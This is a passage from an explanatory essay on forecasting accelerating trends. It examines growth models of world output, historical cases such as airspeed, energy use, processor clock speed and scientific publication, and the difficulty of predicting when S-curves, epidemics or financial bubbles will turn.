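For the period since then, Davidson prefers semi-endogenous growth models, in which people produce ideas but each further improvement takes more research than the last. Steady growth then requires a steadily growing number of researchers. When population rises with output, the same models produce accelerating growth, so they can account for both the acceleration before 1900 and the steady growth afterwards. If world population stops growing, they predict that economic growth will gradually slow.

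This explanation has a weak point. Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at around 1.7%. Supporters can answer that a rising share of Americans went into research, but that share can't rise forever.

Like Scott Alexander, Davidson thinks AI could restore the link by making it possible to use output to pay for more researchers. He would then trust Roodman's equation again, but the equation can't predict when AI will restore the link, because it assumes the link already exists. On this view, the fitted curve shows only how strong the feedback was while it lasted, so 2047 isn't a forecast of when such technology will arrive.

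Davidson also showed that the date depends heavily on the model's growth rate for today, which is too high. On a hyperbola, halving the current growth rate doubles the time left. Roodman's model implies growth of 30% a year by about 2043. Starting it from the recent world average of 3.5% moved the date to about 2075, and starting from 2%, which is closer to growth in the richest countries, moved it to about 2110 or later. Davidson doesn't claim these versions are better, since growth may have been unusually slow lately, but a model that starts at twice the actual growth rate skips the slowest part of the acceleration it predicts.

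### What would separate these views?

The accounts differ most about growth before 1500 and growth in the next few decades.

| Account | Before 1500 | The next few decades |
|---|---|---|
| One accelerating curve | Growth rises with the size of the economy, with setbacks | Growth climbs well above 7% a year and explodes around mid-century |
| A one-off industrial transition | No lasting rise between early farming and about 1500 | No further acceleration unless something new causes it |
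| A sequence of exponential modes | A constant rate within each mode | An abrupt change to a much faster mode, at an uncertain date |
| Acceleration while output produces people | Growth rises with population | Growth slows as population levels off, unless machines replace the missing researchers |

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues that the choice between a smooth curve and separate phases makes little difference to whether explosive growth is possible this century, since Hanson's extrapolation from phases is at least as dramatic as Roodman's from a smooth curve. Garfinkel partly agrees. He says that two past jumps in the growth rate could, on a simple count, make at least one more jump more likely than not, but this doesn't tell us when it would happen. A smooth curve would be evidence that acceleration is normal for the economy and due to resume soon, whereas if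 there were only two jumps in 12,000 years, the next could be very far off.

Better data on the period from 5000 BC to AD 1500 would help most, because the smooth curve predicts a large rise in growth during that time and the phases predict almost none. Christiano thinks China's population record is the only existing series that could provide evidence on its own, and he believes a noisy smooth curve would fit it well. Radiocarbon dates could add more evidence if archaeologists can correct for changes in what people left behind. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly used them to measure prehistoric growth rates directly in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (2015). Researchers have also compared such dates with the ages of skeletons in early European cemeteries and found that the two records agree fairly well.

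The Americas could also provide an independent test, because they had almost no contact with Europe, Asia and Africa before 1492. If Kremer is right, growth should have sped up there too, but later, because fewer people were producing ideas. Roodman considered this test but dropped it because the figures for the Americas are too few and too uncertain.

Current growth is much easier to measure. At recent rates, world output will be twice its 2019 level by about 2040. Roodman's formula would then imply growth of more than 10% a year. If actual growth is still around 3%, the formula's rate will be more than three times the actual rate, up from about twice.

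## Which accelerating trends levelled off, and what stopped them?

We may not know until about 2040 whether world output has left its fitted curve for good. Some other accelerating trends levelled off long enough ago that we know what stopped them and can check old forecasts of where they would lead. The historian Henry Adams made one of the earliest such forecasts, with two possible end dates, 1921 and about 2025.

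### Henry Adams's square-root rule

Late in life, Henry Adams wanted to turn history into a branch of physics. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), he borrowed the idea of phase changes from physical chemistry. Ice turns suddenly into water, and water into steam, at particular temperatures and pressures. Adams treated human thought as a substance that changes phase in the same way, with acceleration in place of temperature and the attraction of nature's forces in place of pressure.

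He believed that society's power had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900. That estimate was probably much too high, since world coal output grew less than a hundredfold. He compared the growth with the fall of a comet that passed the sun in 1843, but the comet accelerated far too slowly to match. He found electricity a better model and took from it a "law of squares", in which the average motion in each phase is the square of the average motion in the phase before. He then assumed that each phase lasts the square root of the previous phase's length.

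| Phase | Length | End |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 90,000 years | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 years | 1900 |
| Electric | About 17.5 years | 1917 |
| Ethereal | About 4 years | 1921 |

The mechanical phase began with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes and ended with the dynamo. The last phase is named after the ether, which physicists of the time thought filled all space. In that phase people would think in pure mathematics, and thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities". If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the next two would last 20 and about 4.5 years, which gives the later date of about 2025.

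Adams suggested that thought might then enter a long stationary period, like the one John Stuart Mill had foreseen. He also suggested that people might instead gain control of cosmic forces, with results as surprising as the change from water to steam.

Adams's dates depend on an arbitrary choice of unit, because the square root of a length of time changes with the unit used. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the electric phase would last 60 months, or five years. The ethereal phase would then last about eight months, and thought would have reached its limit in 1905, before he wrote the essay. The same calculation gives 1978 in decades and 2205 in centuries.

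The rule doesn't lead to a singularity either. Repeated square roots approach 1, so later phases would last about 2 years, 1.4 years and 1.2 years, but never less than a year. Adams ended the sequence in 1921 only because he couldn't conceive of a phase beyond pure thought. He wrote that he was guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing" until a physicist took up the problem.

### How fast can people travel?

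Half a century later, forecasters were fitting curves to the top speed of vehicles, which they could measure. In 1953, members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew such a curve to persuade people that spaceflight was near. It implied that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity in late 1957 and, soon afterwards, the escape velocity needed to leave the Earth for good. Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957, and a Soviet probe flew past the Moon in January 1959.

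In his 1961 essay *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine plotted the speed of human travel over time and extended the curve. It began with a person running at about 10 mph in 30,000 BC and continued through horses at 30 mph, trains at 128 mph by 1905, aircraft and finally rockets. Stine noticed that each kind of vehicle improved quickly and then approached a practical limit, but a faster kind always took over. The combined curve bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so growth was superexponential. The extended curve reached "near-infinite speeds" by 1982, and Stine worried that he was being too cautious.

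Forecasters call a line drawn over a series of S-curves an envelope curve, and Kurzweil's forecast for computing relies on the same idea. Robert Ayres, a physicist and economist, had defended the method, but his *Turning Point* (2006) raised serious objections to the belief that economic growth would continue as before. He called the economy's inertia the strongest argument for continued growth and acknowledged having made that argument himself.

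The speed record for aircraft was much less regular than Stine's combined curve.

| Period | Record at start and end (mph) | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1906–1913 | 26 to 127 | 3 years |
| 1913–1923 | 127 to 267 | 9 years |
| 1923–1945 | 267 to 606 | 19 years |
| 1945–1965 | 606 to 2,070 | 11 years |
| 1965–1976 | 2,070 to 2,193 | 135 years |
| Since 1976 | 2,193 | No increase |

Aircraft speeds took longer and longer to double in the propeller era, doubled faster again with jet engines, and then almost stopped doubling. The science fiction writer Damien Broderick thought that Stine had joined several unrelated histories into one trend. In *STINE*, Broderick (1997) pointed out that runners keep breaking records too, but nobody expects them to run a mile in a tenth of a second. Physics also rules out infinite speed, because nothing material can go faster than light. Even accelerating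 a 100-tonne ship to 99.99% of the speed of light would take about as much energy as the world now uses in 1,000 years.

Aircraft speed stopped rising far below any such limit. On 28 July 1976, Eldon Joersz and George Morgan flew an SR-71 Blackbird, an American spy plane, at 2,193 mph over California. This is still the fastest flight by a piloted jet, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Fastest Jet Flight in History*. The SR-71 had first flown in 1964, so the record didn't mark a new advance in engineering. Officials wanted to set some records for the country's bicentennial, as Woolen explains in *Mission Possible*.

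Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the airspeed record to three or four generations of engines. It says the last generation reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h (2,200 mph), and there wasn't enough economic or regulatory will to develop a better one. The lack of will is the more convincing explanation, because other aircraft have flown much faster. The X-15, an American rocket plane, had already reached 4,519 mph in 1967, and an uncrewed aircraft with an air-breathing engine reached 6,755 mph in 2004. In space, Apollo astronauts travelled at nearly 25,000 mph in 1969, and hardly anyone has gone faster since.

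Engineers could have built faster piloted jets, but few customers wanted to pay for them. Air friction heats a plane's skin at high speeds, so the SR-71 needed a body made mostly of titanium. Satellites could photograph enemy territory without risking a pilot, and fighter pilots often needed range and manoeuvrability more than a higher top speed.

The aerodynamicists Giuseppe Gabrielli and Theodore von Kármán had studied the price of speed in 1950. Ingenia's *What Price Speed* explains their measure,

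E = P/(W·V)

where P is a vehicle's power, W its weight and V its speed. Power divided by speed is energy per unit of distance, so E indicates how much energy it takes to move a given weight a given distance. Ships mostly fell between 0.001 and 0.01, land vehicles between 0.01 and 0.1, and aircraft above 0.1. Each step to a faster kind of transport therefore required roughly ten times as much energy for the same weight and distance.

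### Airliners and the ban on sonic booms

Airliners nearly tripled their cruising speed between the DC-3 of 1936 and the first Boeing jets of 1958. A US government study from the early 1970s, in which NASA took part, listed the new Boeing 747's cruising speed as 580 mph, and most airliners today fly at about that speed or slightly slower. *Slowdown* (Ammous, 2017) found that commercial flights take longer than they used to. Concorde flew passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it used far more fuel per passenger than subsonic airliners and never sold widely.

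Regulation also kept airliners slow. In 1973, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States to protect people from sonic booms. Researchers couldn't identify an acceptable level of exposure. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposes to replace the ban with a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot on the boom's pressure at ground level. The National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) says the agency considers this only a first step, with new rules on take-off and landing noise still to come.

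The ban can't explain why the speed record stopped rising. It never applied to military aircraft, which held the record, and progress had almost stopped eight years before it came into force. But it removed much of the market for fast airliners, and with it a reason to make supersonic flight cheaper.

Expert opinion was little help in predicting that aircraft speed would level off. In 1967, the aeronautical engineer F. H. Clauser, quoted in *Conservatives*, wrote that old forecasts of aircraft speed and other technologies always turn out too cautious because engineers imagine a natural barrier that will flatten the curve. That may have been true of past forecasts, but aircraft speed was already levelling off when he wrote.

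A speed record also measures only the fastest vehicle. Ausubel, Marchetti and Meyer emphasise in *Toward Green Mobility* that new kinds of transport spread slowly and raise average travel speed as people switch to them. The average can therefore keep increasing for decades after the record levels off. Almost nobody travels at 2,000 mph, but airlines now carry roughly ten times as many passengers as in 1976, so many more people travel at 500 mph.

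### Energy use per person

Faster vehicles need more energy, and Stine had a curve for that as well. It implied that by 1981 one person would control as much power as the Sun produces. In 1961, the average American used about 8 kilowatts, including petrol and the fuel burned in power stations. The Sun produces about 4 × 10^26 watts. To reach that, energy use per person would have had to double about 75 times in 20 years, or about once every three months.

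Energy use per person in the United States grew by about 1.5% a year in the 1950s and by nearly 3% a year between 1960 and 1973. It peaked in the 1970s at about 12 kilowatts, less than double its 1950s level, and is now about a fifth lower. In Britain it also peaked in the 1970s and has fallen by more, while in Japan it kept rising until the early 2000s.

Energy use per person stopped growing when oil became expensive. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973–74 and more than doubled again at the end of the decade. People bought smaller cars, insulated their homes and turned down the heating, and the US government set fuel-economy standards. But when oil became cheap again in the mid-1980s, energy use per person didn't return to its old trend, so high prices can't be the whole explanation.

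By then, most American households already had a car, central heating and a refrigerator, and a second refrigerator is less useful than the first. The machines also became more efficient. A typical new American refrigerator uses about a quarter of the electricity of one from the early 1970s, although it is larger. Steelmaking and other heavy industry became a smaller part of the economy, partly because Americans imported more goods. The energy used to make those imports isn't counted in the American figures.

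No physical limit stopped the growth of American energy use per person, since people in Iceland and Qatar use far more and world energy production kept growing. Average income in the United States has more than doubled since 1973, even after inflation, so Americans found ways to become richer without using more energy. Adams measured the progress of society by its power, so if he had lived to see energy use level off, he might have taken it for his stationary period, even though progress continued by most other measures.

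Most official forecasts in the early 1970s expected energy use to keep growing quickly. The physicist Amory Lovins, a well-known exception, sketched a path in 1976 on which total American energy use would level off around 2000, far below the official forecasts. Actual use in 2000 was close to his figure. His success was partly luck, because he presented the path as a choice the country could make, and the country ended up with a different mix of energy sources from the one he described. But he had looked at what people used energy for and how much they could save, which a fitted curve can't show.

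### Why processors stopped getting faster clocks

Clock speed is the number of steps a computer processor takes per second. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 0.74 megahertz (million steps per second) in 1971, and its first Pentium ran at up to 66 megahertz in 1993. By late 2004, a Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz (billion steps per second). The doubling time had fallen from a little over three years to about two, so growth was faster than exponential.

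Clock speed then almost stopped rising. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* compares that Pentium 4 with an Intel chip from 2014, which normally ran at 4.0 gigahertz and could briefly reach 4.4. Wired Wisdom gives a maximum of 6 gigahertz for 2024 and labels it extreme. If clock speed had kept doubling every two years, it would have reached about 4,000 gigahertz by then. Light travels less than a tenth of a millimetre in one clock cycle at that frequency, so a signal couldn't cross even a small part of the chip before the next cycle began.

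Heat stopped the growth much earlier than the speed of light would have. A chip's power consumption is roughly

P = C·V²·F

where C is its capacitance (how much charge its circuits hold at a given voltage), V is the voltage and F is the clock speed. In 1974, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed how to make transistors smaller without making the chip hotter. Suppose engineers divide every dimension and the voltage by a factor S. Capacitance falls by S, V² falls by S², and the clock can run S times as fast. The power of each transistor therefore falls by S². Since S² times as many transistors now fit into the same area, the heat per square centimetre stays the same. This is Dennard scaling.

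Chip makers didn't follow this recipe exactly. In the 1990s, voltage fell only by a factor of about the square root of S, while clock speed rose by about S² (Horowitz, 2014). In the formula, capacitance and V² then each fall by a factor of S and F rises by S², so the power of each transistor stays the same. With S² times as many transistors in the same area, heat per square centimetre rises by S². A typical new generation had an S of about 1.4, so heat should have doubled each time. Many power-saving designs delayed the problem, but in the early 2000s processors reached the limit of what cheap air cooling could handle. University of North Dakota's *The Power Wall* shows that clock speed and power rose together for decades and then both levelled off, over nine generations of Intel processors.

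Lowering the voltage further would have reduced the heat, but transistors also had to switch off properly. The New York Times' *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004) reported that some layers in a transistor were only five or six atoms thick, so current leaked even when the transistor was off. Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, told the newspaper that "classical scaling is dead". Intel had planned to sell a 4-gigahertz Pentium by the end of 2004. It postponed the chip in August and had abandoned it by mid-October, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004).

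In 2001, Intel's Patrick Gelsinger warned that, at the current pace, chips would give off as much heat per square centimetre as a nuclear reactor by about 2005. Intel had still been talking about 10-gigahertz processors, and in 2005 AnandTech asked what had happened to them. Intel knew that heat was a limit, but underestimated how soon it would end the growth in clock speed.

Computing kept improving because chip makers began using the extra transistors to put several slower processors, called cores, on the same chip. A Pentium 4 in 2004 had about 125 million transistors, and 20 years later a leading AI chip had about 100 billion on a single piece of silicon, so the number doubled about every two years.

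Adding cores speeds up only the work that programmers can divide up, so it can't fully replace a faster clock. If a tenth of a program has to run step by step, even a million cores can't make it more than ten times as fast. Graphics and neural networks consist mostly of calculations that chips can do side by side, so they gained far more from extra cores than most office software did. Extra cores also produce heat, a problem that *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* discussed in *Communications of the ACM*.

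### A ceiling for science

Scientific publication, by contrast, kept growing after the physicist Derek de Solla Price predicted a ceiling. While teaching in Singapore, Price stacked the volumes of the Royal Society's journal by date, starting from 1665, and noticed that the height of the piles rose exponentially. *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) showed that the number of journals had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early 18th century. Price called this a "fundamental law", according to Pendlebury's *Science's Go-Go Growth*, but knew that such growth couldn't last.

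Price estimated that science had grown about 100,000-fold in three centuries, according to the foreword to *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, a later edition of his book. He argued that it could not grow another hundredfold in the same way, because there would then be more scientists than people. He therefore expected growth to follow a logistic curve, which levels off. Researchers have since proposed several other models, but none is generally accepted, according to the book chapter *Publication growth in science*.

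Price's argument about the number of scientists was sound, but it showed only that growth had to slow within about a century. A hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings, which is 65 to 100 years at the rates he measured. Price nevertheless suspected that the slowdown had already begun.

Half a century later, Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim found that the number of publications still seemed to be on an exponential curve, contrary to Price's prediction. In the excerpt that Digital Scholarship published, they mention the growth of worldwide research networks and of the places where scientists can publish. Most recent counts put growth at 4–5% a year, down from the 7% that Price reported in 1965. But scientists still publish more new papers in most years than in the year before, so the curve hasn't passed an inflection point.

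Price's prediction about spending was more accurate. US spending on research and development had been growing much faster than the economy. Its share of national income peaked at slightly under 3% in 1964, a year after his book appeared, and didn't rise clearly above that level for about half a century. Publications kept growing partly because other countries, above all China, built up large research systems, so the limit on what the US would spend did not stop science as a whole from growing.

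Counting papers also exaggerates the growth of knowledge if researchers split their results into more papers to improve their careers. Price could therefore be wrong about publications but right that important discoveries grow more slowly than publications. Nobody has a reliable count of important discoveries, for the same reasons that lists of historical milestones are unreliable.

### Walls, missing buyers and other routes

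| Trend | Fastest growth before the bend | When it bent | Main cause | Did anyone foresee it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed record | Doubling in about 11 years in the jet age | Mid-1960s | High cost and few buyers | Engineers had predicted barriers, but too early |
| US energy use per person | Nearly 3% a year | 1970s | High prices, then efficiency and weaker demand | A few people, including Lovins |
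| Processor clock speed | Doubling every two years | About 2004 | Heat | Yes, at least three years ahead |
| Scientific publications | Doubling every 10 to 15 years | Slower growth, but no ceiling so far | Limited money and people in rich countries | Price expected a ceiling that hasn't appeared |

World population, which bent because people wanted fewer children, belongs with energy and aircraft.

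*Better Forecasts*, an overview of forecasting methods, lists four kinds of limit on technology: physical, perceptual, utility and structural. A screen reaches a perceptual limit when people can no longer see extra detail. Clock speed reached a physical limit. Aircraft speed mostly reached a utility limit, because flying faster was no longer worth the price, although the ban on sonic booms could count as a structural limit.

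Of these cases, computing recovered best, even though clock speed had run into a physical limit. Demand for computing was still growing when clocks stopped getting faster, so companies had good reason to spend billions on another route, parallel computing. Faster planes were also possible, but airlines made more money by filling larger, more efficient ones. This suggests that progress is more likely to continue past an obstacle when many people are willing to pay for the next step. A few cases can't establish a general rule, though, and strong demand would not have helped if parallel computing had been impossible.

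Some limits are also easier to remove than others. A government can repeal a ban within a few years, and a new use can bring buyers back. Electricity demand per person could rise again in rich countries if electric cars and data centres need more power than efficiency saves. But no change in law or demand would let a 2004 processor run at 10 gigahertz on cheap air cooling.

Whether a trend has stalled depends on what people wanted from it. Judged by clock speed, progress ended in 2004, but someone who wanted to train a neural network would hardly have noticed. Forecasts about a singularity usually concern a broad ability, such as producing goods or solving problems, so a stall in one narrow measure is weak evidence against them. The evidence is stronger when no other way of achieving the same ability is improving, as with crewed spaceflight after Apollo.

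### Why stalled trends give no base rate

The trends in the table are famous cases, chosen because growth stopped or because a well-known forecaster expected it to stop. They help show how trends end, but not how often. Four stalls would mean much more among five accelerating trends than among 500, and nobody has counted the others. Since all physical growth must stop eventually, the useful number would be the share of accelerating trends that level off within a given period, such as 20 years.

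People can just as easily choose cases that point the other way. *The Next Wave* (2011), a technology magazine of the US National Security Agency, noted that predictions of an end to the growth of computing power had repeatedly been wrong. After looking back at forecasts from the 1960s, the economist John Kay concluded in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that electronics was so exceptional that it made people exaggerate the pace of change elsewhere. Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, found that some old predictions failed completely, such as a forecast of personal helicopters that could land on a lawn, while others succeeded spectacularly and many fell in between.

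A fairer test would use a list made before the outcome was known, such as the one in Stine's essay. He claimed in 1961 that all trend curves would head for infinity before 2000, and he gave several examples. Two of them, the length of historical cycles and the amount young people must learn, are too vague to check, but the others are clear enough.

| Stine's trend | His forecast | What happened |
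|---|---|---|
| Speed of crewed vehicles | Nearly infinite by 1982 | Almost no increase since 1969 |
| Energy controlled by one person | The Sun's output by 1981 | US use per person peaked in the 1970s |
| Life expectancy | No natural death for people born after 2000 | In the US, a rise from about 70 to 79 years |
| World population | No room left early in the 21st century | Still rising, but more and more slowly |
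| Circuits in a computer | Perhaps four billion, his figure for the brain, by 1970 | Engineers passed this number decades late, and it is still rising fast |

None of the five trends came close to infinity. Two stalled, two kept rising without accelerating, and one continued to grow exponentially for decades. These five are a better guide than a list of famous stalls, but they are a very small sample, and the one enthusiast who chose them probably did so because they were rising so steeply.

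Researchers could get a better answer by taking a statistical yearbook from 1960, selecting every series whose doubling time had been shrinking, and counting how many levelled off in the next 20 years. They would still have to decide which series measure the same thing. In a similar study starting in 2000, for example, clock speed would count as a trend that stalled and transistor count as one that continued, although both describe the same chips.

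## Can anyone tell in advance when a curve will bend?

In 2001, Patrick Gelsinger warned that heat would soon limit clock speeds. He could see this coming because engineers can calculate how hot a chip will get, and he could not have seen it from a table of past clock speeds alone. The early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about its ceiling, so forecasters who rely only on the curve can miss a bend that is close or predict one that doesn't come.

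### Two ceilings, one beginning

Suppose two quantities each start at 1 and at first double every 10 years. Both follow logistic curves, but one levels off at 1,000 and the other at 10,000.

| Year | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 10,000 | Lower curve is below the higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 20 | 3.99 | 4.00 | 0.3% |
| 40 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 1.3% |
| 60 | 60.2 | 63.6 | 5% |
| 70 | 114 | 126 | 10% |
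| 80 | 204 | 250 | 18% |
| 100 | 506 | 929 | 46% |
| 120 | 804 | 2,906 | 72% |
| 200 | 999 | 9,906 | 90% |

The gap between the curves doesn't reach 10% until year 70. If each measurement can be wrong by 10% in either direction, the two ranges overlap until year 80, which is 20 years before the lower curve's inflection point.

Real forecasters have a harder task, because they must also estimate the starting value and the growth rate from the same noisy data. For example, a curve that starts at 1.1, doubles every 10.65 years at first and levels off at 10,000 stays within 10% of the lower curve in the table for 90 years. By then, the lower curve has reached a third of its ceiling. Modis's view that the bend is too large to miss at 13% of the ceiling is therefore too optimistic for data this noisy.

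Modis and Alain Debecker had measured this uncertainty by fitting about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. By the rule of thumb in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994), if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling is uncertain by less than 20%, with 90% confidence. But the first half of an S-curve ends at the inflection point, so the ceiling becomes fairly certain only when growth is about to slow. The margin also assumes that growth is logistic.

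S-curve fits also usually put the ceiling too low, according to *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007), because fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow. Modis compensates by making several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

Getting each data point accurate to within 10% can also be hard. When Modis updated his curve of American AIDS victims after ten years, he found that the old figures had changed by up to 80%.

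### Epidemics

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, concluded that nobody can precisely forecast an epidemic's turning point while cases are still rising. Epidemics ought to be easier to forecast than technology, because scientists know how infections spread, health authorities count cases every day, and growth must end at the latest when the virus runs out of people to infect.

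They used a model of an epidemic under lockdown. Each day a share q of susceptible people go into confinement, and a share p of confined people leave it, because they have essential jobs or ignore the rules. While only a small part of the population is infected, the growth rate of cases eventually settles at

β·p/(p + q) − d

where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and d is the rate at which infected people recover or die. If the result is negative, cases peak and then fall. If it is positive, growth slows down but remains exponential.

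One of their simulations used values typical of their fit to Spain in March 2020: β = 0.425, d = 0.021, q = 0.062 and p = 0.007. Cases double every 1.7 days at first and about once a month later. The curve bends sharply, but the epidemic isn't under control. If 0.3% of confined people left each day instead of 0.7%, cases would peak. But during the bend, the two epidemics look much alike.

With data up to 29 March, the model gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. The peak came around 18 April. This doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because Spain closed all non-essential businesses the day after the data ended. Governments and the public react to a growing epidemic, and their reactions change the quantities forecasters are trying to estimate.

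Even when Castro and colleagues fitted the model to error-free data they had generated themselves, the growing phase was compatible with very different futures, because exponential growth magnifies small differences in the estimates. The end of the epidemic remained unpredictable even after the peak, when the estimated date on which confirmed cases would fall below 1,000 had a range of about three months.

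Forecasters usually recognise turning points only afterwards. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* examined the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, which levelled off and then started a second wave. Its method could detect each turning point five to ten days after it happened. With data up to 25 May, the estimate for the final number of cases was 223. Four days later it was 271, and by early June it had settled at about 249.

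For the Zika outbreak in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the final size settled only once the data went slightly past the turning point. But it also noted that mosquitoes become scarce in May each year, so the turning point would probably come before May 2016. Like the heat calculation for processors, this prediction relied on information other than the curve itself.

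### Dates for the end of a bubble

Financial bubbles are the best test of forecasts from curves with a singularity, because there are many bubbles and most end within a few years. The physicist Didier Sornette, who also refitted the population curve, has published many such forecasts.

Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, explain bubbles by imitation. A rising price attracts buyers, who push it up faster and attract still more buyers, so the growth rate itself rises. They take the singularity date of the fitted curve as the time when this process has to end, in a crash or a substantial correction. The price never becomes infinite. Without a term for oscillations, the formula is

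ln(price) = A − b·(t_c − t)^m

where A and b are positive constants and m is between 0 and 1. At the date t_c, the bracket is zero and the logarithm of the price is simply A. Only the growth rate, b·m/(t_c − t)^(1−m), goes to infinity.

Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011) add in *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model* that bubbles often, but not always, end in a crash, and that the formula doesn't apply after t_c. Many crashes also happen without a bubble. In one study of 49 extreme falls, Sornette and a colleague attributed 25 to bubbles and 22 to outside events.

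Some of the forecasts did well. In June 2005, Sornette and a colleague warned that the American housing market would change radically by mid-2006, and house prices peaked that year. On 10 July 2009, Sornette's group gave a 60% chance that the Shanghai stock market would turn between 17 and 27 July, and an 80% chance that it would turn between 10 July and 10 August. *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* (2010) reports that the market peaked on 4 August and fell by 22% that month. Only the wider window included the peak.

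People remember successful forecasts more easily than failed ones, so the group began a stricter test in November 2009. The researchers wrote down their forecasts but published only a digital fingerprint of each document, which would reveal any later change. About six months later they released all the forecasts, including the failures.

*The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009) began with forecasts for four bubbles. Brazil's main share index and the gold price changed course within the forecast windows. A bond index had already changed course shortly before the forecast, and cotton was still in a bubble, by the group's own measure, when the results came out.

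In a later, much larger round, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) identified 27 bubbles in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* and gave end dates for 25. They scored the results themselves, by a method they called "somewhat subjective", and gave at least 15 of the 25 dates the top mark and at least three the lowest. At least 20 of the assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November 2010, the last day of data, so most of the forecasts depended on the same market-wide fall and were not separate tests. Some of that fall may have happened before the fingerprint went online on 12 November.

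Other checks were less favourable. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law mode* (2010) discusses two predictions published before the expected crash, one right and one wrong. *On the nature of the stock market* describes a trial in which the method predicted 30 crashes in 63 trading days, far too many to be useful.

These results make it plausible that prices which rise faster and faster are close to a change, but they don't establish that the fitted date is much better than a guess. Long historical trends are even harder to judge. Sornette's group could scan thousands of daily price series, whereas Roodman had 36 values for one world economy.

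### Plateaus that forecasters announced too soon

Forecasters who expect a curve to bend can be just as wrong. In his Astral Codex Ten essay on sigmoids (S-curves), Scott Alexander collects cases in which experts repeatedly predicted that a trend would level off, but it continued.

One is solar power. The energy researcher Auke Hoekstra compared the solar capacity the world added each year with the projections in successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. The agency repeatedly projected that yearly additions would level off near their current value, but they kept rising. The world added about 17 gigawatts in 2010 and nearly 600 in 2024.

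The agency's scenarios show what would follow from the policies that governments have adopted or announced, and the agency says they are not forecasts. The subtitle of the 1960 population paper made its date conditional in a similar way. But governments kept adding policies and panels kept getting cheaper, so the agency's condition failed every time. Anyone who used the scenarios as forecasts would have been badly misled.

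The United Nations has made a similar mistake about falling birth rates. In several countries birth rates have dropped steadily for years, while each new UN projection has shown the decline slowing or stopping soon. The UN expected this because birth rates in some European countries had recovered slightly after falling to very low levels. But in South Korea the rate fell from 1.24 children per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023, before rising a little. Errors like this help explain why the UN keeps lowering its forecasts of world population.

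People have predicted the end of Moore's law so often that Peter Lee of Microsoft joked that the number of people predicting it doubles every two years. In 1999, the Intel engineer Paul Packan warned in *Science* that chip makers would soon face problems with no known solutions. Chip makers found solutions, and the number of transistors on a leading chip doubled about 13 more times over the next 25 years.

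Some of these announcements were at least partly right, because "Moore's law" can mean several things. When Nvidia's Jensen Huang called it dead in 2022, he meant that chips were no longer getting cheaper as they used to. That was largely true, although the number of transistors was still growing. Packan's warning was also partly right, since leaking current helped end the growth of clock speed five years later.

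A bias towards low ceilings, like the one Modis found in curve-fitting programs, may have contributed to some of these errors. An S-curve fitted to AI time horizons in early 2026 also flattened too soon. But Alexander chose his examples because the forecasts had failed, so they can't be used to estimate a base rate, and neither can the famous stalls.

### How far ahead do technology trends hold?

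Researchers can avoid hand-picking cases by testing one simple rule on every technology for which they have data. In this method, called hindcasting, they pick a past date, make a forecast using only the data available then, and compare the forecast with what happened.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues did this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) for the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They compared six rules, including a generalised Moore's law and Wright's law. The generalised Moore's law assumes cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which an aircraft engineer proposed in 1936, assumes cost falls by a constant percentage each time total past production doubles.

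Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as good. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grew exponentially. If production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by 20% every three years. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one rule's forecast is far off, the other's is usually off by a similar amount in the same direction.

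Nagy and colleagues tested a rule that combined the two. It fit past data well but forecast so poorly that they dropped it from their final comparison. A more flexible formula can fit chance ups and downs in past data that won't recur. This is another reason not to judge a singularity forecast by how closely its curve fits history.

Forecasts further into the future had larger errors. The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grew linearly by about 2.5% for each year ahead. For example, a forecast of the cost of solar electricity that used data up to 2009 gave 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 it gave 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range rose from twice the central forecast in 2020 to more than five times the central forecast in 2030.

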